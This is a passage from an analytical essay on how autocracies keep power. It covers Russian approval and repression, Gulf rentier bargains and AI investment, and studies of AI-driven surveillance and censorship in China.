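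War spending cannot explain the jump in March 2022 either, because approval rose before the money arrived and while the economy was shrinking. But it may explain why approval stayed high afterwards. Wages rose across the economy as the army and arms factories competed for workers, and the state offered recruits large signing bonuses. If war spending was the main reason approval stayed high, support should have risen most among soldiers' families and in towns with arms factories, and it should fall there first when the money runs out. National approval figures don't separate out these groups, so they can't show whether support rose most among them.

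The end of the war would help distinguish between the explanations. Suppose that Putin made peace on terms most Russians could accept, cut military pay and arms orders, and kept the laws against his critics. If support rests on nationalism, it should hold up even in towns that lost their arms contracts. If it rests on war incomes, it should fall most in those towns. If the regime depends mainly on repression, private support could fall everywhere without much protest, and the regime would be in most danger when it eased the threat of punishment.

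While the war continues, researchers could learn more by following the same people over several years and by comparing regions that raised their recruitment bonuses at different times. List experiments could help estimate how much support is sincere if they also measure support for a leader whom respondents can safely judge, such as Castro, to correct for undercounting.

The timing suggests that nationalism best explains the 2014 surge in approval, that war incomes probably helped to prolong the 2022 surge, and that repression best explains why falling approval has not turned into a serious challenge.

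### From spin to fear

*Spin Dictators* (2022), by Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman, contrasts two ways of running an autocracy. A dictator who rules by fear punishes opponents harshly and publicly to deter others. A spin dictator manipulates information to convince people that he governs well. He keeps violence rare and hides it, because visible repression would suggest that he has something to fear. He may leave a few critical newspapers open and jail an opponent for fraud instead of dissent.

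*Spin Dictators* uses Putin in the 2000s as one of its main examples. Growth made it easier for him to persuade Russians that he was competent, because he could point to real improvements. A weak economy makes that harder for a ruler, and repression becomes more tempting. Rosenfeld's *The Popularity Costs of Economic Crisis* applies the same logic to regimes that combine elections with authoritarian practices, arguing that a loss of popular support pushes them towards riskier methods such as fraud and coercion.

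Russia has moved a long way from spin to open intimidation. Treisman argued in 2022 that the shift was largely complete. Since March of that year, spreading what the state calls false information about the army has carried a sentence of up to 15 years. The opposition leader Alexei Navalny, whom the state prosecuted first for fraud and later for extremism, died in an Arctic prison in February 2024.

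The change is incomplete, because the Kremlin still tries to persuade people. In a November 2026 Levada poll, 67 percent of people who got their news from television said the country was going in the right direction, while 51 percent of those who used YouTube channels said it was going the wrong way. People choose media that suit their views, so this does not prove that television changed anyone's mind. Elections help the Kremlin persuade people less than they once did. *Noch eine Scheinwahl in Russland* (Fischer 2026) argues that parliament can hardly serve as a source of legitimacy any more.

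The state uses digital controls for both methods. It has cut off mobile internet for millions of people, usually citing the threat of Ukrainian drones, and has moved to block Telegram and the virtual private networks people use to evade censorship. Since September 2025, sellers have had to install MAX, a state-backed messenger, on new phones. This makes it easier for the authorities to steer people towards approved channels and potentially to monitor what they write.

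Facial recognition helps the state target particular people. In 2019 Nikolai Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist, and police arrested him in the metro several days later. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights, including by using facial recognition to identify and find him. The same year, Moscow's military commissar said the city's cameras would help find men due for conscription.

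Some of these controls annoy people who did not oppose the regime. Re: Russia reports that internet restrictions had disrupted the lives of two thirds of Levada's respondents by March 2026. The Ukrainian outlet United24 Media reports that trust in Putin fell from 76 to 71 percent in a week in a state-linked poll after the moves against Telegram and VPNs. Russians were also worried about taxes, the war and the economy, so the restrictions may not have caused the fall. Still, an internet shutdown makes daily life worse for everyone, while facial recognition can single out a protester without disturbing other passengers. A regime that wants to control people and still please them therefore has good reason to prefer facial recognition to shutdowns.

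### Losing support without loosening control

In the 2000s, Russians rated Putin more highly when they thought the economy was doing well, which supports the premise that ordinary citizens will accept an autocracy that delivers prosperity. But his regime has also lasted through years when it delivered much less, so we can't assume that a prosperous autocracy survives because of its prosperity. China's government might also have survived a long slump by relying on nationalism and its police.

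Public approval is a poor guide to whether officials and other insiders accept a ruler. In June 2023, more than 80 percent of Russians told the pollster Levada that they approved of Putin, yet that month the Wagner mercenary group seized a military headquarters in Rostov and sent a column towards Moscow. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, called off the march after a deal with the Kremlin.

According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of Treisman's account, food shortages drove Mikhail Gorbachev's popularity to a record low in 1990 and 1991, officials began to defy his orders, and some of them attempted a coup. The Soviet Union collapsed within months. Gorbachev had already loosened censorship and allowed competitive elections, so his opponents could organise and Yeltsin could win office as his rival. Putin has given his opponents no comparable opportunity to organise or win office.

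Losing performance legitimacy can lead a state to become more repressive rather than liberalise, as has mostly happened in Russia. The government made concessions after the protests of 2011 but soon replaced them with harsher penalties. Approval stayed low after the pension reform, and in 2021 the state jailed Navalny and banned his organisation as extremist. Re: Russia notes that protest increased in both periods but never threatened the regime, and that the state was more repressive in the second period and is even more repressive today.

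Putin's survival does not show that his system can outlast him. Autocracies seem most at risk after a change of leader, and Russia has not had a real change since 1999.

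## The Gulf states: wealth that does not depend on citizens' work

The six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman) have relied mostly on oil and gas income. They have therefore needed much less from their citizens than Russia's government, which needs people to staff arms factories, fight in Ukraine and pay taxes. The Gulf monarchies are the closest existing example of the situation AI might create, in which a state grows rich without its citizens' labour.

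### The rentier state

A rentier state gets most of its income from rents, such as oil revenue, and little from taxing its citizens' work. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, gave the standard definition: rents dominate the economy, they come from abroad, only a few people produce them, and the government receives most of them. The foreign source matters because a rent paid at home needs a productive economy to pay it. The Arab oil states of the time fitted this definition well, since oil supplied more than 90 percent of their budgets and 2 to 3 percent of the labour force produced it.

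Hazem Beblawi, an economist who later became Egypt's prime minister, and his co-editor Giacomo Luciani drew a political conclusion, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Oil money goes straight to the state.
2. The ruler can therefore tax little and hand out jobs, subsidies and free services.
3. Citizens who pay little and receive a lot make weaker demands for representation.
4. So the ruler can keep power without sharing it.

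Kuwait began the hand-outs in the early 1950s, when Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim bought land from notable families at prices that bore little relation to its market value. Later, nearly every citizen in the Gulf states could count on a government job. Beblawi remarked that civil servants usually saw their main duty as being in the office during working hours. Merchants got their share through laws that required foreign companies to sell through local agents.

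Much of this is payment rather than legitimacy in Weber's sense. But some citizens may sincerely think that a ruler who shares the country's wealth has earned the right to rule.

### Do taxes bring demands for a say?

The claim that lightly taxed people demand less of their rulers is the weakest part of the argument. It relies on the history of England and France, where subjects demanded representation when kings tried to tax them. The political scientist John Waterbury found little evidence that this had happened in the Middle East, where heavy taxes had caused revolts but no pressure for democracy.

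Recent Gulf history supports Waterbury. The Baker Institute's *Subsidy Reform and Tax Increases in the Rentier Middle East* says that theorists expected the whole pact to collapse if the state broke its side. During the long oil slump of 1986 to 2004, none of the six monarchies dared to raise energy prices or bring back old taxes. From 2014 several raised prices, and people complained loudly on social media, but the pact survived. Saudi Arabia introduced a value-added tax of 5 percent in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, but Saudis still don't elect a national parliament.

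The evidence that spending prevents unrest is mixed. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of new spending and Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars. Neither monarchy faced a serious challenge that year. Bahrain's king also offered families money, but huge crowds still demanded reform, and he put down the protests with the help of Saudi and Emirati forces. Bahrain had less oil money to share and a Shia majority with long-standing grievances against the Sunni ruling family, so hand-outs may work only where they are large and people don't feel excluded.

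### Does oil hinder democracy?

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) was the first careful statistical test of that question, with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Ross used each country's fuel exports as a share of GDP to predict its democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. He controlled for income, religion, the earlier score and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Each percentage point of GDP from fuel exports lowered the score by 0.0346. Kuwait's fuel exports were about 46 percent of GDP, so on this estimate oil lowered its score by about 1.6 points.

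When Ross added a term for the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated oil effect shrank considerably, to 0.0138, or about 0.6 points for Kuwait. Being on the Peninsula was itself associated with a score 3.7 points lower. Nearly all of these states export oil, so the two influences are hard to separate in the regression. Still, something other than oil, such as the region's history of family rule, may explain much of the Gulf's autocracy.

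Ross also tested the steps of the argument. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and sales were more democratic, but controlling for this reduced the oil effect by only 17 percent. Controlling for government consumption reduced it by 7 percent, and for military spending by 6 percent. The tax effect disappeared after two or three years, so he inferred that people respond to a tax rise right away or not at all. If he is right, any political effect of the 2020 Saudi tax rise should have appeared long ago.

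According to a footnote in the same article, the oil effect was not statistically significant with country fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself. Haber and Menaldo (2007) challenged the finding on this point in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*. They traced exporters back to before they had oil and compared them with similar countries that found none. Venezuela and Colombia, for example, were both poor and authoritarian when Venezuela struck oil in 1917. If oil held back democracy, Colombia should have become more democratic than Venezuela. Across their cases, they found no effect of oil or minerals on democracy, positive or negative.

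These country-by-country tests left out Saudi Arabia and Kuwait because both were major oil producers before they became independent. They also left out Oman, whose type of regime had not changed since independence. The final version, published in 2011, covered more countries and reached the same conclusion.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that the relationship had changed. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies controlled most of the world's oil trade and kept most of the profit. In the 1970s, governments seized these companies' local assets or forced better terms on them, as oil prices soared. From 1940 to 1980, oil-producing autocracies and other autocracies democratised at almost the same rate. After 1980, the others did so more than twice as often, and five times as often when the researchers counted as oil producers only countries producing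 at least $500 of oil per person. When they allowed for a break around 1980, the effect of oil also remained when they included country fixed effects.

The reply is convincing about the pattern but less so about its cause. The break came at the start of the worldwide wave of democratisation that Huntington described, so oil may have mattered only once other autocracies came under pressure. Both explanations could be true, since rulers who controlled oil money would have been better able to resist that pressure. Either way, oil helped keep autocrats in power only once they controlled the income from it.

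### Rich without modernising

Treisman thinks the Gulf monarchies may fit modernisation theory, though they are an obvious objection to it. He argues that they grew rich without modernising. Oil exports push up the exchange rate, which makes other exports expensive and keeps factories from developing, including the kind of textile and clothing factories that gave many women elsewhere their first paid jobs. Gulf adults also have less schooling than is normal for countries so rich, and citizens depend on the state.

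If Treisman is right, the Gulf shows only that income doesn't threaten an autocracy when it comes without the changes that growth brought to South Korea or Taiwan. It doesn't show that an autocracy could safely go through those changes. Saudi Arabia's recent reforms are a test of this, because they are bringing some of them. By official figures, more than a third of Saudi women now work or look for work, about twice the share of a decade ago.

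### Three ways to keep power

Oil-dependent states have had different kinds of politics. Kuwait depended on oil as heavily as almost any country, yet it had the strongest parliament in the Gulf. Sheikh Abdullah, who started the hand-outs, approved a constitution in 1962 that let an elected assembly question ministers and force them out. Citizens living on oil money used the assembly's powers for decades, often to demand more of that money.

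On 10 May 2024 Kuwait's new emir, Sheikh Meshal, dissolved the assembly a few weeks after an election and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* (2024) explains that this gave the emir and his government the power to make laws. He blamed deadlock and corruption, and said he would not "allow democracy to be used to destroy the state" (translated in Verfassungsblog's *The Emir Giveth, the Emir Taketh Away*, 2024). He was placing government performance above democratic procedure. The suspension probably had some public support, because many Kuwaitis had watched Dubai and Doha build while their own politicians quarrelled, but Kuwaitis have not been allowed to vote on it.

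The repression has since gone further. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the country's highest court sentenced at least five former members of parliament to one to three years in prison. The rulings concerned online posts that challenged the emir's powers or insulted judges. The court also ruled on posts criticising compulsory fingerprint and face scans.

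Qatar's experiment was shorter. In 2021 Qataris elected 30 of the 45 members of the Shura Council, an advisory body with limited powers. The election law excluded many naturalised citizens and caused an angry dispute among tribes. In November 2024 the government held a referendum on ending these elections, and 90.6 percent of valid votes were in favour, on a turnout of 84 percent (International IDEA's *Constitutional referendum ends Shura Council elections* (2024)). The new rules removed everyone's vote for the council rather than extending it to the excluded naturalised citizens, and made all citizens eligible for appointment.

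Saudi Arabia has loosened social controls without opening its politics. Under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the religious police lost the power to arrest people in 2016, cinemas reopened in 2018 and women gained the right to drive that June. A few weeks before the driving ban ended, the police arrested several of the women who had campaigned against it. In October 2018 Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul. The social changes have made daily life much freer for many Saudis, especially women. But by granting these freedoms itself and punishing those who demanded them, the monarchy made clear that it decides which freedoms Saudis have.

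### Workers with no political claim

The Gulf economies depend on work done mostly by foreigners, who build the towers, drive the taxis and staff many of the hospitals. Only about 13 percent of Qatar's residents are citizens, according to International IDEA. In Saudi Arabia, which has far more citizens, foreigners made up about 42 percent of the population in the 2022 census and a larger share of private-sector workers.

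These workers have almost no way to turn their economic importance into political influence. Their right to stay depends on a job, strikes can end in deportation, and very few can become citizens. Beblawi described how citizens also earned income from them through the sponsorship system. A foreigner who wanted to practise a trade needed a citizen, the *kafil*, to lend his name, and paid him a share of the proceeds.

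In the Gulf states, the people who produce are separate from the people with a claim on the state. In Europe, factory workers could demand the vote partly because employers and armies needed them and could not send them home. Gulf citizens have some standing to demand the vote but cannot stop the economy by refusing to work. They also gain from limiting citizenship, since each new citizen takes a share of the oil money.

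Rulers can use citizens' dependence on state benefits against them. Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people since 2024. In August 2026 it also took away naturalised Kuwaitis' right to vote or stand for election, according to Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026). People who lose their citizenship may also lose a state job, free healthcare and a housing loan.

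### The bargain in 2026

Gulf governments have tried for a decade to make the bargain cheaper. Under its Vision 2030 plan, Saudi Arabia aims to build industries outside oil and move citizens into private-sector jobs. By official figures, unemployment among Saudis fell to 7 percent at the end of 2024, meeting the 2030 target early. The Emirates introduced a 9 percent tax on corporate profits in 2023 and require private firms with at least 50 employees to make Emiratis a growing share of their skilled staff. Oman plans to introduce the Gulf's first personal income tax in 2028, at 5 percent and only on high earners.

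Oil still supplied about 60 percent of Saudi government revenue in 2024, and the 2026 budget, approved before the war, planned a deficit of 165 billion riyals ($44 billion). The Public Investment Fund, the state fund that pays for much of Vision 2030, wrote down the value of its giant building projects by about $8 billion in its 2024 accounts. The Emirati scholar Abdulkhaleq Abdulla has called the Gulf economies "post-oil and post-rentier". The Belfer Center doubts this and considers a productive economy a distant prospect, though it thinks the region is good at finding new rents.

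Then the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, cut off much of the old rent. Shipping nearly stopped in the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil supply. In April the IMF expected the six monarchies' economies to grow by 2 percent in 2026, but by October it expected them to shrink by 4.8 percent (Nagraj (2026), in *IMF forecasts 4.8% Gulf economic contraction in 2026*). IANS's *IMF sees Gulf economies shrink in 2026 as Hormuz closure bites* (2026) gives forecast contractions of 16.7 percent for Kuwait, 15.6 percent for Qatar and 11.3 percent for Bahrain. Saudi Arabia suffers less because it has other export routes. Oman, which had reformed its economy before the war, has been almost unharmed, according to Sergie (2026), in *Gulf faces economic contraction nearly as acute as COVID shock*.

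The IMF forecasts a steep recovery in 2027, but the forecast assumes the strait begins to reopen in March, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Forecasts Double-Digit 2026 GDP Contractions in Four Oil Exporters* (2026).

These falls are far deeper than anything Putin has faced, but they are a poor test of whether citizens will desert a ruler who stops delivering prosperity. People can blame Iran or the countries that attacked it. Lost exports also reduce government revenue first, and citizens on state salaries feel the loss only if the ruler cuts their pay. Kuwait can delay such cuts for years because its sovereign fund holds about $1 trillion by outside estimates, or more than $600,000 for each of its roughly 1.5 million citizens. Bahrain has heavy debts and no comparable fund, so the bargain would probably break there first.

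The war may do more lasting damage to the plans for an economy after oil. The Gulf has long used its reputation for stability to attract trade, talent and investment (Al-Monitor, 2026), and foreign engineers and bankers can leave if they no longer consider it stable.

### Buying into AI

AI is the most visible bet the Emirates and Saudi Arabia are making on a new source of income. Abu Dhabi created MGX, a state-backed AI investment company, in 2024. Its leading AI firm, G42, is building a campus planned for 5 gigawatts of computing, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. OpenAI and other American companies joined in the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE and announced in May 2025. The same month, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched its own AI company, Humain, which aims to reach about 6 gigawatts by 2034. Gulf funds have also bought shares in the leading American laboratories.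 MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic.

Both governments also want to use AI in their administration. Abu Dhabi budgeted 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) for 2025 to 2027 to become what it calls the first fully AI-native government, with more than 200 AI tools and every process automated. The UAE's federal government set up an office in 2025 to use AI in drafting laws, and said this could speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 percent. The Saudi data and AI authority counts 66 of the 96 objectives of Vision 2030 as related to data and AI. These are the governments' own plans and promises, and none measures whether services improved.

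Automating the administration also conflicts with the bargain, because a government job in a rentier state is partly a way to give a citizen money. If an AI system does the work of a thousand clerks, the ruler saves no money unless he stops paying them, and that would take away one of their main reasons to accept his rule. Abu Dhabi has promised that its strategy will create 5,000 jobs, which suggests that its government sees the problem.

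### How far AI income would resemble oil income

Shares in foreign AI companies would fit Beblawi's definition almost perfectly. The profit comes from abroad, a few fund managers handle it, and the state receives it. Data centres that serve foreign customers come close, since they employ few people once they are running. In both cases, a ruler could fund the state without relying on citizens' work, as with oil.

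The comparison with oil is weakest on ownership. Oil strengthened autocrats only after they took control of it, and Gulf computing today looks more like the oil industry of the 1950s. American firms design the best chips and own the strongest models, and the US government decides how many chips leave the country. In November 2025 it approved exports to G42 and Humain equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips each. A government that seized an oil field in 1973 could keep pumping oil, but one that seized a data centre now would soon have outdated machines and no legal way to buy the next generation. Chinese chips and freely available models could partly reduce this dependence, though their quality is somewhat lower.

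Much of the income from computing also goes to pay for chips, as a rough calculation with 2025 prices shows. OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts, or some $13 billion per gigawatt a year. At that price, Humain's planned 6 gigawatts would bring in about $80 billion a year. But the chips for one gigawatt cost around $35 billion and may last five years, so chips for all 6 would cost about $42 billion a year, leaving $38 billion before electricity, buildings and staff. The Saudi government received about $200 billion from oil in 2024. Computing on this scale could help pay for the bargain but could not replace oil, unless the price of computing rose a great deal or the state also owned a share of what the AI systems produced.

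Computing is also more mobile than oil. Buyers of Gulf oil had to come to the Gulf, but a company can rent computing in Texas or Norway if the Gulf becomes dangerous or its government unreliable. Rulers therefore have a reason to keep courts and contracts dependable for foreign investors, but no similar reason to listen to citizens. The Emirates already run separate commercial courts for international business.

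The Gulf states can hire from abroad the few thousand specialists needed to run data centres. But using AI well throughout an economy may take a large educated workforce, and modernisation theorists expect such a workforce to demand a say in government. That pressure would weaken if AI systems came to do the skilled work themselves.

Oil revenue paid for foreign workers, who had to agree to come and could leave, and whose home governments have occasionally forbidden them to go. AI could do part of their work directly, so its effect on citizens' bargaining power outside the Gulf might be much greater than oil's. In the Gulf, rulers could replace the foreign workers first and keep paying citizens' salaries in return for their acceptance.

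## AI surveillance and the autocrat's information problem

Gulf rulers mostly pay for public acceptance. AI may also let an autocrat rule with less of it, by making opponents easier to find and protests harder to organise. Surveillance adds to performance legitimacy only when it gives people something they want, such as fewer burglaries.

The same cameras can catch burglars and find the organiser of a strike. Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, interviewed Molly Roberts, a leading scholar of Chinese censorship. She said that many Chinese people support facial recognition because of crime, and that the state then extends it to political offences. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, argue that citizens weigh the risks of each measure against its benefits. They may therefore accept street cameras but object to more intrusive surveillance, especially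 if they know that the state wants it for control.

### Does facial recognition reduce unrest?

The best evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), co-written by David Yang, whose account of the Party's methods appeared earlier. The paper examines whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition, whether the purchases reduce later unrest, and whether the firms that sell the technology become more innovative.

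"AI-tocracy" uses data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database that extracts events from news reports. It also matches 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 to 7,837 facial-recognition firms. Police and other security agencies signed 28,023 contracts with these firms. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

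Prefectures, which are mostly cities with their surrounding counties, bought more of this technology in the quarter after unrest. An increase of 18 events, or one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), was followed by roughly 0.7 of an extra AI contract, or about 0.20 standard deviations. The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter.

Something else might have caused both the unrest and the AI purchases. A building boom, for example, could provoke disputes over land and also fill the treasury. The economists therefore used the weather as an instrument for unrest, much as Acemoglu and colleagues had used savings rates for income. Suppose people are protesting in several parts of China on the same day, and a thunderstorm keeps them at home in one city but not in another. If the dry city has more unrest and then buys more AI, the unrest is probably the reason, because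 a storm has little to do with police budgets.

Beraja and colleagues used a statistical procedure to select the combinations of 18 weather measures and same-day unrest elsewhere in China that best predicted local unrest. Using only this predicted unrest, they estimated a larger effect on purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Bad weather could also affect purchases by reducing local incomes and tax revenue, but controlling for both made no difference.

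Measuring whether the technology works is harder. Troubled places buy more of it, so a simple comparison could make AI look as if it caused unrest. The economists instead asked whether weather that favours unrest produced less of it where police already had more AI. In simplified form, they estimated

unrest = b₁·W + b₂·A + b₃·(W × A)

where W is how far the weather favours unrest and A is the stock of AI that security agencies had bought by the previous quarter. The estimate of b₁ was 0.92 and that of b₃ was −0.23. A one-unit rise in W therefore raised unrest by 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock of AI, but by only 0.69 in one whose stock was a standard deviation larger. AI reduced the effect of the weather by a quarter. Where police had bought many cameras as well, the reduction was more than half, while cameras without AI had no clear effect.

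The estimate for AI alone has a standard error of 0.12, so the true reduction could be anything from almost nothing to about half. Although the weather is random, the stock of AI is not, and prefectures that bought a lot of it may have policed protest better in other ways. But AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-security bodies made no significant difference, so the result does not simply reflect a local government's enthusiasm for technology.

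The data end in 2020 and cover one technology. They also measure protest, which is a poor guide to discontent. Unrest can fall because people fear being identified by a camera, even if their opinion of the government has not improved. The study is therefore evidence that AI strengthens control, but it does not show whether AI affects legitimacy. Beraja and colleagues add that they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

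In the two years after winning a first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Police contracts give firms access to huge collections of face images, and firms can reuse what they learn from these images in commercial products. Firms with such contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from a non-security agency in a prefecture with similar unrest. The economists use the term "AI-tocracy" for this cycle, in which repression pays for innovation and innovation makes repression more effective. But they counted registered products, most of which were probably small improvements, and did not measure whether facial recognition drew talent away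 from other fields.

### Arrests in place of clinics

A government that can identify its opponents may also have less reason to please everyone else. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, divides a regime's opponents into radicals, who organise protests, and moderates, who might join them. A ruler who can't tell them apart has to spend money on things everyone can use, such as clinics and schools, to discourage the moderates from protesting. Once the ruler can identify the radicals through surveillance, arresting them is cheaper. Xu concludes that better information for a dictator makes citizens worse off.

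He tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a digital surveillance programme that China's police proposed in 1998. By 2005, about 40 prefectures had finished its first phase, mainly population databases and systems for tracking identity cards. The other 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups. County governments in the early group spent 11.6 percent more on public security than they otherwise would have, or 3.6 percent more by a method that allows for their earlier spending. He treats these figures as upper and lower limits on the effect.

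The second phase added street cameras, starting with about 660 pilot counties. The number of political prisoners there nearly doubled relative to other counties, though from a base of only about one prisoner per county every eight years. The gap had closed by 2017, which Xu suggests may be because the police had already arrested most dissidents or because people had learned to hide.

Counties with a completed first-phase system spent about 29 million yuan more a year on security than the others, and 31 million less on welfare. Areas that piloted the cameras had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds than expected, but the pilots had no significant effect on school enrolment or the number of welfare centres.

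Xu found slower growth in welfare rather than cuts. Nationally, surveillance and social programmes expanded together, with rural medical insurance spreading to most villagers in the same years as the Golden Shield. Most of the systems he studied also predate modern AI. Still, his results count against the idea that AI will help an autocracy both control its people and provide for them, because a regime with better control may choose to provide less.

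Surveillance may spread with little resistance. Xu (2022) found that digital surveillance deters people from taking part in politics, as human informers do, but is less intrusive and so can expand quickly. But its effect on ordinary behaviour may wear off. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that people follow rules more closely when they know the state is watching, but become less careful as they get used to it and learn what they can get away with.

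### Why bad news travels slowly

Besides finding known dissidents, a ruler needs to know how many ordinary people are unhappy and which policies are failing. Officials at each level of the hierarchy can make the figures look better before passing them up, so the ruler may learn of a failure only when it is too large to hide. David Yang saw this information problem in every autocracy, and it contributed to the famine under Mao.

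In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) describes how censorship stops discontented people from discovering how many they are, but also keeps the ruler ignorant. Some regimes therefore run secret opinion polls or invite petitions, and controlled elections can serve the same purpose. None of these methods is reliable, and small incidents brought down apparently secure governments in East Germany and Tunisia.

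The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI would remove this handicap. Dictatorships can gather everyone's data in one place, and machine learning improves with more data, so centralisation could become "their decisive advantage in the 21st century" (quoted by Farrell). Automation can also bypass officials who have something to hide. When China automated its air-pollution monitors in the 2010s, the economist Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that reported levels of coarse particles jumped by 35 percent, apparently because local officials had been understating them.

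### Training on silence

A pollution monitor measures something that fear cannot change, but most political information comes from people. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace expect AI to reproduce the evasions of the people who supply it. If officials falsify statistics, a model trained on those statistics will be wrong too. Its mistakes may then reinforce themselves. If the model labels a district disloyal, the government will send more police there, and they will make more arrests, which will seem to confirm the label. Democracies have this problem as well, but their journalists and courts can expose it.

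Farrell and colleagues offered this as a plausible argument but did not test it. Eddie Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* gives evidence for a similar claim, which he calls the "authoritarian data problem". People under repression censor themselves, so their posts contain few examples of the opinions the state wants a model to detect. According to Farrell, Yang used 10 million Weibo posts and a model that a Chinese social media company used to score posts for political sensitivity.

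Yang found that AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. The loss was greater in a crisis, when people start saying what they really think, according to his abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Adding more censored posts to the training data barely helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which was uncensored, helped significantly. Free speech abroad can therefore make an autocracy's censorship more accurate. Yang also warns, in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, that Chinese censorship and propaganda can influence AI that developers in democracies train.

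This may explain why facial recognition seems to work better for the police than Eddie Yang's findings would suggest. People can hide their opinions for years, but few hide their faces every day, so the data problem should be worst for systems that judge what people think and much milder for systems that record where they go.

Large language models have probably reduced the problem since Eddie Yang's work. They are trained on enormous amounts of text, much of it from outside China, so they can recognise criticism that nobody has posted on Weibo. But they cannot recover a fact that every official has left out of the record.

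### The blank-paper protests

The protests of November 2022 tested both views. For almost three years, China had tried to eliminate Covid with mass testing, lockdowns and a phone app that gave each person a coloured health code. On 24 November a fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed at least ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had trapped them. Within days people were protesting in Shanghai, Beijing and many other cities. They held up blank sheets of paper, and some in Shanghai called for Xi to step down.

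China had perhaps the most extensive surveillance system in the world, but it did not prevent the blank-page protests. Censors also struggled, because a blank page contains no forbidden words and people reposted videos faster than platforms could remove them. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, cites the blank pages as evidence that the government reacts slowly to forms of dissent it has not seen before. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist who hopes the government will remain slow to react, but Eddie Yang's results also predict this kind of failure.

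The protests are weaker evidence that the leadership was ignorant. It had relaxed some of the rules on 11 November, so it knew at least that they were doing harm. Local officials went on locking people down. They could lose their jobs over an outbreak, and better data would not have changed that.

Surveillance worked better once the protests had begun. Police used phone location data to trace people who had been nearby, and called or visited them. The demonstrations soon stopped, but the government also abandoned most of its Covid controls on 7 December, so we can't tell whether fear or the concession ended the protests.

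Five months earlier, officials in Henan province had turned the health codes of more than 1,300 people red to keep them from protesting. The red codes barred them from travelling. Many of them were trying to recover frozen savings from local banks, and officials could target them because they knew who the depositors were. Most of the November protesters, by contrast, had no record of dissent, and no list would have included them.

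Pan told Truex that the lockdowns caused a backlash because they disrupted daily life for much of the population. She doubts that surveillance will meet much opposition if it harms only a few people and everyone else notices less street crime.

### Language models at work

Chinese platforms now use AI for most first-round censorship. WeChat, Weibo and the video app Douyin scan posts automatically and leave ambiguous cases to human reviewers, according to Law. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi and Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. One WeChat user then sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality. The message appeared on the sender's computer, vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague.

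A dataset that leaked in 2025 suggests how language models are changing this work. It contained about 133,000 examples of content for a model to check, on subjects such as corrupt police, rural poverty and labour disputes. One was an anecdote about fleeting power that used the idiom "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter". A language model can be used to detect the meaning of such an idiom, which a list of banned words would miss. AINews notes that the data refer to "public opinion work", a term that China's internet regulator uses, which suggests that the state built or supported the system. The leak does not show how accurate the system was.

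The government also requires Chinese developers to censor their AI models. Pan, who has tested these models with Xu, said they stopped answering questions about banned topics after the government introduced this rule. The censorship can be clumsy. When she asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about visiting the Great Wall, it deleted the whole conversation, including the ticket times, when Mao came up. Roberts thinks AI currently makes censorship easier because most people get their answers from a few models. But Chinese firms publish many of their models for anyone to download and modify, and Pan notes that users can remove some of the political limits.

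There is less evidence about policing. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned an account, apparently linked to the Chinese government, whose user had asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal to track the movements of Uyghurs by comparing travel bookings with police records. That was only a proposal, but Xinjiang's police have used a similar system for years. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data from checkpoints, phones and official files, and flags people as suspicious. According to a leaked official bulletin, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", their term for detention camps.

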